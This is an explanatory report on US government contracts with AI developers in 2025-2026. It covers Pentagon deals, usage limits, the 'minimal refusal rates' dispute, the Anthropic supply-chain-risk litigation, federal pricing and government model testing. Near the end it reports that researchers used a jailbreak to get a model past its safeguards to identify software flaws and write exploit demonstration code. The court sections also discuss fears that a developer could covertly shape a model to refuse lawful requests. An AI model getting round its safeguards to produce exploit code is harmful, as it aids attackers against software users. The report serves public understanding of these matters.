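In September 2026 a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit gave the public its first detailed view of these agreements. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, from all four companies' deals. The Intercept has also been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles as training data, which could affect its commentary but not the documents themselves.

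Under the agreements, the companies would build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also took on several tasks that have more to do with advice than with software:

- **Sharing information in both directions.** The Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on those plans, report on how well their models performed and predict where the technology was heading. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.
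- **Forecasting risks.** The companies would hold exercises to predict the dangers of coming models, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise".
- **Joint exercises and training.** Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would play through simulated crises with Pentagon staff. Google would also lead seminars on responsible AI.

The companies were advising the Pentagon on how to use the kind of product they were selling it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She would prefer the public to rely on independent assessments. She thinks the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have emphasised risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race.

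The companies have a conflict of interest in making these forecasts, but the Pentagon has a good reason to ask for them, since nobody else knows as much about models that don't exist yet. The arrangement would be more worrying if these were the only forecasts the Pentagon received, and the documents don't show whether they were. The documents show what the companies agreed to do, which may differ from what they did. Later versions of the agreements added more deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions.

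Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI in warfare, notes that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI drew red lines around autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that mention work on "autonomous systems". She thinks this casts doubt on the limits they say they have set. This seems too strong, because the contracts list autonomous systems alongside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, and the term covers much more than weapons that choose their own targets, including supply vehicles and software agents. The documents do show that the companies were working closely with the military well before the public argument about limits began.

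The documents include an amended OpenAI agreement dated 27 February 2026, the day Altman announced the deal for classified networks. Under a new clause, OpenAI would place engineers within the military to help government staff install and use the system. These engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including the commands that run regional operations.

OpenAI says that under the deal its engineers help the government, and that cleared safety researchers are also "in the loop" as a safeguard against misuse. The readable part of the amendment confirms only the helping role. The safeguarding role may be in a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The contents of that section matter a lot, because an engineer who is there to make the system useful to a commander is badly placed to police that commander.

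None of the Google or xAI documents released so far has an oversight section. This is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks when The Intercept published its report.

**"Minimal refusal rates".** AI models refuse some requests, usually for safety reasons. One of the released documents, a version of the OpenAI agreement labelled P00003, provides for "OpenAI Mission Models", which are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says P00003 was a draft from the Pentagon, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed agreement does not include it. The Pentagon says the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

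The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* gives several reasons to doubt a government lawyer's claim that the document was not final. The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted some expanded version of P00003. The lawyer had also first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours and made the claim days later. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date.

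An office that handles hundreds of pages could easily release the wrong file, and a lawyer could easily confirm it without checking. But neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon released the signed P00003, which would have been the fastest way to end the dispute. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government has redacted its text.

OpenAI says the Pentagon did ask for such a model. How alarming this is depends on which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove. A military analyst has legitimate reasons to ask about explosives or missile sites, and a model trained for the public may refuse to answer, so removing some refusals would be reasonable. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means few safeguards or none. OpenAI says it provides no models with "guardrails off", but this doesn't rule out a model with fewer guardrails than the public version.

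### Classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put their technology on its classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports list only seven because the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic and Meta are not on the list.

The Department of War's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies". That is a loose description, since Nvidia mainly sells chips, Oracle mainly sells databases and cloud computing, and Reflection had not publicly released a model by July. The agreements therefore probably cover different things, but the announcement doesn't specify what each company will supply or at what price. The only condition of use it gives is that the technology is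 for "lawful operational use".

OpenAI and xAI had reached agreements for classified systems in February. It is unclear whether the May agreements replaced these or were the same agreements announced again.

Classified work had previously depended on Anthropic. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses for targeting. On 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that all of the Maven work had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports his view that troops using Maven liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael led the Pentagon's side of the break with Anthropic, so he had good reason to praise the replacements.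 His argument that relying on a single supplier was a mistake, regardless of the dispute, is more persuasive.

A company that supplies a model for such work may not know how the military uses it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he did not know. If OpenAI's filters and staff work as the company describes, it would know more about how the military uses its models than Anthropic did.

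### GenAI.mil and the civilian agencies

Most military users reach these models through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for its more than three million troops, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had planned to add Claude too but dropped it because of the dispute over terms. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified material, and the military version of ChatGPT is meant for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

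*GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the portal had 1.3 million users by May and almost 1.7 million by July. In May the Pentagon reported that users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents". Yet in September an official with access told Vincent, "I can't build agents", and said that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. These statements could both be true if the Pentagon counts very simple tools as agents. The user figures include everyone who has tried the portal, so they are a poor measure of how much the military depends on it.

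Outside the military, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices for the whole federal government under its OneGov programme. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 for their models, Google charged 47 cents and xAI charged 42 cents, while Meta offered Llama free (Fortune, 2025). The $1 offer for Claude covered all three branches of government (GSA, 2025).

These trial prices began to give way to payment by use in late 2026. From October, OpenAI's agreement gives federal, state, local and tribal governments a 50% discount for 27 months, with no minimum purchase. A GSA official called this the next logical step after a period in which agencies could try the technology without a long commitment. Anthropic first extended its $1 offer to the end of October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). It then agreed to a 40% discount, also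 with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The civilian side of the government was expanding its agreement with Anthropic in the same autumn that the Pentagon was removing the last of Claude from its classified systems.

GSA estimates that its AI agreements have saved $1.4 billion and widened access for about 3.5 million federal employees. The savings are presumably measured against list prices, which agencies might never have paid. The new pricing will be a better test of demand, because agencies now pay for what they use. It also gives the companies a commercial interest they hardly had when they charged $1, since their revenue will grow as civil servants come to rely on their models.

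The government also wants to set terms for the models, as well as the price, in civilian contracts, and GSA is writing a standard AI clause for them. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the revised draft, such as a possible exclusion of open-source AI and a section on "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

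OpenAI has also deployed models for scientific research and "national security readiness" at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three national laboratories responsible for US nuclear weapons.

### What limits apply?

When OpenAI won its prototype agreement in June 2025, it said the Pentagon would have to follow OpenAI's usage policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. OpenAI could therefore set the limits and change them. Eight months later, its agreement for classified networks allowed "all lawful purposes" with some exceptions, so any limits beyond the law depend on the exact wording of those exceptions.

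OpenAI has published some of that wording. The table sets each of its three public limits beside the corresponding clause.

| OpenAI's public limit | Wording in the published clauses | What the wording leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mass domestic surveillance | The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the ban extends to tracking them with purchased data | Data about Americans that the military picks up while watching someone else |
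| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system will not take over decisions "that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules | Important decisions that the rules let a machine make |

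In September 2026 an OpenAI spokesman said the signed agreement reflects all three limits. In the published clauses, the limits on weapons and high-stakes decisions are only as strong as the military's own rules.

For weapons, those rules are fairly loose. The main Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, pointed out in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that no US law forbids lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its rules, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published text gives a date for the weapons directive, but the sentence that limits autonomous weapons refers only to an undated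 "Department policy". The full contract may be clearer.

OpenAI's better protection against autonomous weapons is a technical limit. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its signals, but less so for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could in principle receive its targets from a model in a data centre. OpenAI would then depend on its filters and staff to detect this use.

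The surveillance clause goes further than the other two because it explicitly covers personal data bought from brokers. US agencies have bought such data for years. When someone asked on X whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse it in bulk, OpenAI's head of national security replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept showed this was wrong, citing a declassified intelligence report from 2022. OpenAI's mistake may have been honest, but it weakens confidence in a contract that relies so heavily on what the law allows.

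Critics focus on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that such wording is a "get out of jail free card", because the Pentagon could do as it liked and then say it hadn't meant to. The Intercept adds that when the government gathers data on Americans while targeting foreigners, it has long treated the collection as incidental and therefore lawful. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling files on citizens from existing databases as "surveillance". Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the contract language OpenAI has published does leave "surveillance" undefined.

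OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The clauses that OpenAI published don't include this promise. OpenAI was working for Cyber Command at the time, but that doesn't necessarily contradict the promise, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. Cyber Command and the NSA are closely linked, though, and one officer has led both at once. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear up such questions only by releasing the contract.

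The published clauses don't settle what happens when OpenAI's filters block a lawful Pentagon request, which is perhaps the most important unknown. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its filters and other technical safeguards. If so, it can in practice block far more than the clauses prohibit. But the Pentagon could reply that it has paid for a system it may use for all lawful purposes, and Altman reportedly told his staff that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the technology.

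Far less is public about Google's and xAI's agreements. A Google spokesperson said its agreement for classified networks is an amendment to its existing contract. The Information reported that the agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, but Reuters could not verify this, according to a story carried by Rappler. Bloomberg Government reported that xAI has a deal to run Grok on classified systems, but xAI has not published the terms. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. It is not public whether Google or xAI wanted or received them.

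A serious argument for the Pentagon's position that contracts should allow any lawful use is that elected governments, unlike companies, are accountable for how they fight wars. Even Khlaaf, who criticises the military's use of these models, finds it worrying that private corporations are deciding matters that are "ultimately state obligations". Warren objects that the law leaves too much room for harm to civilians and intrusion on Americans' privacy. Both this objection and the argument for the Pentagon's position could be right, in which case the remedy would be for Congress to write stricter laws. Congress would struggle to do this well without knowing what the Pentagon has agreed to.

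In a letter dated 6 July 2026, Warren asked for the Pentagon's full terms with each of the eight companies by 20 July, and whether those terms were identical. She asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, how xAI's February terms differed from the May terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company contract language it had refused to give Anthropic. She also asked about the use of AI to select targets, the analysis of bulk data on Americans, and how the Pentagon tests models before choosing between them. She complained that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the substance of the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

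### The agreements by company

| Company | Agreement | Date | Ceiling or price | Limits made public | Is the text public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Pentagon prototypes | July 2025 | $200 million | Amodei says it never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | In part, heavily redacted |
| Anthropic | Civilian agencies | August 2025, new terms in October 2026 | $1, then a 40% discount | Not known | Main terms only |
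| Google | Pentagon prototypes | July 2025 | $200 million | Not known | In part, heavily redacted |
| Google | Classified networks | Announced May 2026 | Not known | Lawful use only, according to the Pentagon | No |
| Google | Civilian agencies | 2025 | 47 cents | Not known | Main terms only |
| Meta | Civilian agencies | September 2025 | Free | Not known | Main terms only |
| OpenAI | Pentagon prototypes | June 2025 | $200 million | OpenAI's usage policies | In part, heavily redacted |
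| OpenAI | Cyber Command training | October 2025 | $3.5 million | Not known | No |
| OpenAI | Classified networks | 27 February 2026, with additions on 2 March | No separate figure | The three limits above | Selected clauses and a redacted version |
| OpenAI | Civilian agencies | 2025, new terms in October 2026 | $1, then a 50% discount | GSA's standard AI terms | Main terms only |
| xAI | Pentagon prototypes | July 2025 | $200 million | Not known | In part, heavily redacted |
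| xAI | Classified networks | February 2026, and May 2026 through SpaceX | Not known | Lawful use only, according to the Pentagon | No |
| xAI | Civilian agencies | September 2025 | 42 cents | Not known | Main terms only |

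## What happened when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over terms?

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare for about two years before it objected to them. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but the two limits had been in place from the start. During those years the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The fullest public account of how the relationship broke down is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed.

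### From negotiation to ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. From 4 December, Amodei and Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses.

Amodei had a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models might remove the objection about weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

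On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which left Michael little room to compromise. The argument was also becoming public. Amodei published an essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

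Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is dangerous to rely on, while compelling Anthropic to supply it implies that the Pentagon cannot do without it.

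Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, began dropping Claude within days.

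After Hegseth announced the designation, Michael wrote a four-page memo on Monday 2 March to justify it, calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Yet on the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here", but no agreement followed.

### Two designations under two laws

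The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate statutes, and each led to its own lawsuit.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A defence law that Congress drafted in 2010 | A procurement law of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Anyone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
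| Effect on Anthropic | Excludes it from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for it |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in the D.C. Circuit and one in California. It could not bring all its claims before one court because the 2018 Act lets an excluded supplier petition the D.C. Circuit directly, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). The California case also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

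On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended all the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war. Contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts, although Lin's order protected Anthropic's business with the rest of the government.

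On 3 September, a week after Lin's final ruling, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right, even though the statement looked like defiance of the courts, because Lin had no power over the second designation.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

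Lin decided the free-speech claim by asking first whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions, and then whether the government had shown that it would have done the same without the criticism.

On the first question, Lin relied mainly on what officials had written. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the government had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. On the second question, the government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms would have led to the same result even if the company had kept quiet. But its lawyers also said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its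 contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented that result.

She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply. A reply could have corrected the main warning in the memo, Michael's mistaken claim that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The company can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The model doesn't change by itself, and any replacement has to pass the Pentagon's tests first. The government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. According to the Northern District of California, the government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

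Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, which has little to do with a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The Pentagon had also skipped some required steps. It had to tell Congress what milder measures it had considered, but it listed none in its letters. Its own rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

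Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic was the easiest point to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, a right Anthropic had never contested.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. Their central finding was that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing national security work that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On this view, Anthropic could be a risk without any malice, by building its own reading of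 a disputed contract into its next model.

Anthropic's lack of access to installed models did not settle the matter for Katsas. At the hearing in May, he said that the Pentagon would need a new model within about three months, and that it would be "totally different from the AI of today". Anthropic can't alter the model the military is using now, but it decides how to train the replacement. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas and Rao also raised the concern that Claude is opaque.

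The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its speech (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). It accepted that Hegseth could exclude the company immediately on urgent national security grounds, and considered it his responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology.

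Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not meet the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. In May she had said she could see no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

The majority is right that a developer can shape a model in ways that a customer may struggle to detect. Testing helps, but a model could behave well in every test and still refuse in a situation that nobody thought to try. But this is true of every developer's models. OpenAI has similar red lines and, if it controls its filters as it says, can probably block military requests more directly than Anthropic ever could. The difference is that Anthropic had refused the terms.

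Refusing openly is also poor evidence that a company plans to interfere in secret. A supplier that meant to sabotage the military's models would have done better to sign the contract and say nothing. The Pentagon could reply that it feared quiet resistance by people who sincerely believed they were right, which is more plausible than sabotage by an enemy. But that fear would apply to any supplier with strong principles and a complicated product.

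Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises how the majority read the statute, objecting that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association whose members sell technology to the government, warned of wider uncertainty for contractors. CCIA had filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic, so its warning is unsurprising, but its members do have to work out which disagreements might now count as a security risk.

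### Can both rulings be right?

The two courts applied different laws to partly different actions. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while the 2018 Act doesn't. Lin also had to judge the government-wide ban and the ban on private business, which were not before the D.C. Circuit.

The courts disagree about motive, and the documents give each some support. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose again when it went to the press. The refusal and the publicity came in the same weeks, so their effects are hard to separate. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for the broadest measures. A disagreement over military contract terms could explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems, but not why a housing regulator had to stop using it or why an arms manufacturer could not use it for its payroll.

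On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the original panel or by all of its judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required.

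The full court had not acted on the petition by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against her August ruling too.

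### Who should decide on lawful military use?

The Pentagon's case rests partly on the accountability of elected governments, which companies lack, and partly on commanders' need to know in advance that a tool will do what they ask. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. This is only his account, and Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession. But if he described it accurately, an officer in an emergency would have needed a company's permission to do something the law allowed.

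Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the Pentagon, makes a careful version of this case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" supplier staying in the supply chain while keeping control over lawful uses. The government added that if it only stopped buying from Anthropic, Claude would remain in other contractors' products. That is a real problem, but Lin noted that Michael never mentioned it in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules seem to offer ways to address it.

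Anthropic accepts much of the Pentagon's argument. In his February statement, Amodei said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only that a supplier may refuse to sell on certain terms, and that the government may then buy from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Labelling the company a security threat does a different kind of harm than not buying from it, because the label frightens off customers who don't object to the terms.

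Former military service secretaries filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google, whose companies stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Both groups worried that people who understand the technology would stop raising concerns about it. The government did little to ease that worry in California, where its lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when Lin asked whether it could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

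These two positions are compatible up to a point. The Pentagon can demand any lawful use and stop buying from suppliers that refuse, and a supplier can refuse without becoming an enemy. An early analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, combined the two positions. It argued that Claude gave genuine cause for concern about the supplier's reliability, but that the designation went further than the law allowed.

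Neither side behaved perfectly. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a defence software firm, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it. Amodei also wrote a memo to his staff on 27 February in which he called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies". The Information published the memo on 4 March, and the government later cited it in court. But the memo could not have prompted the designation, because Hegseth had signed the designation the day before the memo became public.

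### Claude in wartime

The military reportedly used Claude to identify targets in Iran after the ban. Trump's order allowed for a phase-out, so this did not violate it. But the Pentagon was relying on Anthropic's model in combat while it prepared and defended the designation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company might sabotage operations. The Pentagon may have had no replacement ready.

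The reported use didn't necessarily break Anthropic's rules either. Its terms barred lethal autonomous warfare, which is different from a model suggesting targets and people deciding whether to strike them. The public evidence doesn't show whether the people making those decisions in Iran had the time and information to make them properly.

Amodei's statement that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab is consistent with the court record. According to the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, and its limits on military use were purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. This helped Anthropic in court, because a company that can't monitor or access a model can't sabotage it during an operation. But it also made the limits weaker, because Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon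 had ignored them.

Parts of the government also kept working with Anthropic. In April the company began offering Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks about it. News outlets reported at about the same time that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon, which was supposed to be removing Anthropic's products.

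The removal took longer than planned. In the first week of March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to complete it, until the start of September. Soon after that deadline, about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved, and the target for finishing was October.

### What it cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The government offered no evidence against these forecasts, but they came from a party to the case and assumed that the broad bans would stay in force. Lin suspended those bans after four weeks.

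The losses Anthropic could document by then were smaller. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about being associated with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a project for the Food and Drug Administration. The small sum the Pentagon had committed under the 2025 prototype agreement hardly mattered. It isn't clear when Anthropic's Pentagon contracts ended. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the Pentagon cancelled them after the designation, but government lawyers argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

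The government cited Anthropic's rising revenue and valuation as proof that the designation had done no real damage. Lin gave this little weight because her order had suspended the measures. But the designation under the 2018 Act remained in force throughout, and Anthropic still completed its record flotation in November. Anthropic clearly had enough other business to afford losing the Pentagon as a customer. The wider ban, which could have forced every defence contractor to choose between Anthropic and the military, did not last long enough to show what it would have cost the company.

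## What ties exist apart from US contracts?

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in two courts, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The order did not enforce any contract between Anthropic and Commerce. Governments can also learn about and influence developers by testing their models, and people move between jobs in government and at developers. Developers spend money to influence governments, and several have ties to states other than the US.

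### Testing agreements

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main US testing body. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Meta was in neither announcement.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, because evaluators learn little about what a model could do if it refuses dangerous requests. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified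 settings.

CAISI has no power under these agreements to block a launch. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the benefits, so a developer that receives a bad result may fix the problem or go ahead anyway. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power over launches either. A bad result could still stop a release indirectly, if the company's executives decided to hold the model back or officials used some other power in response.

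Outsiders would have trouble learning of such a result. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

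Three days later, the government told Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

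A report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, caused the suspension. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and used it to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension kept little from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and the government has not published its evidence.

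The government did not publish the order or say which law it relied on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often sent such "is-informed" letters to American firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

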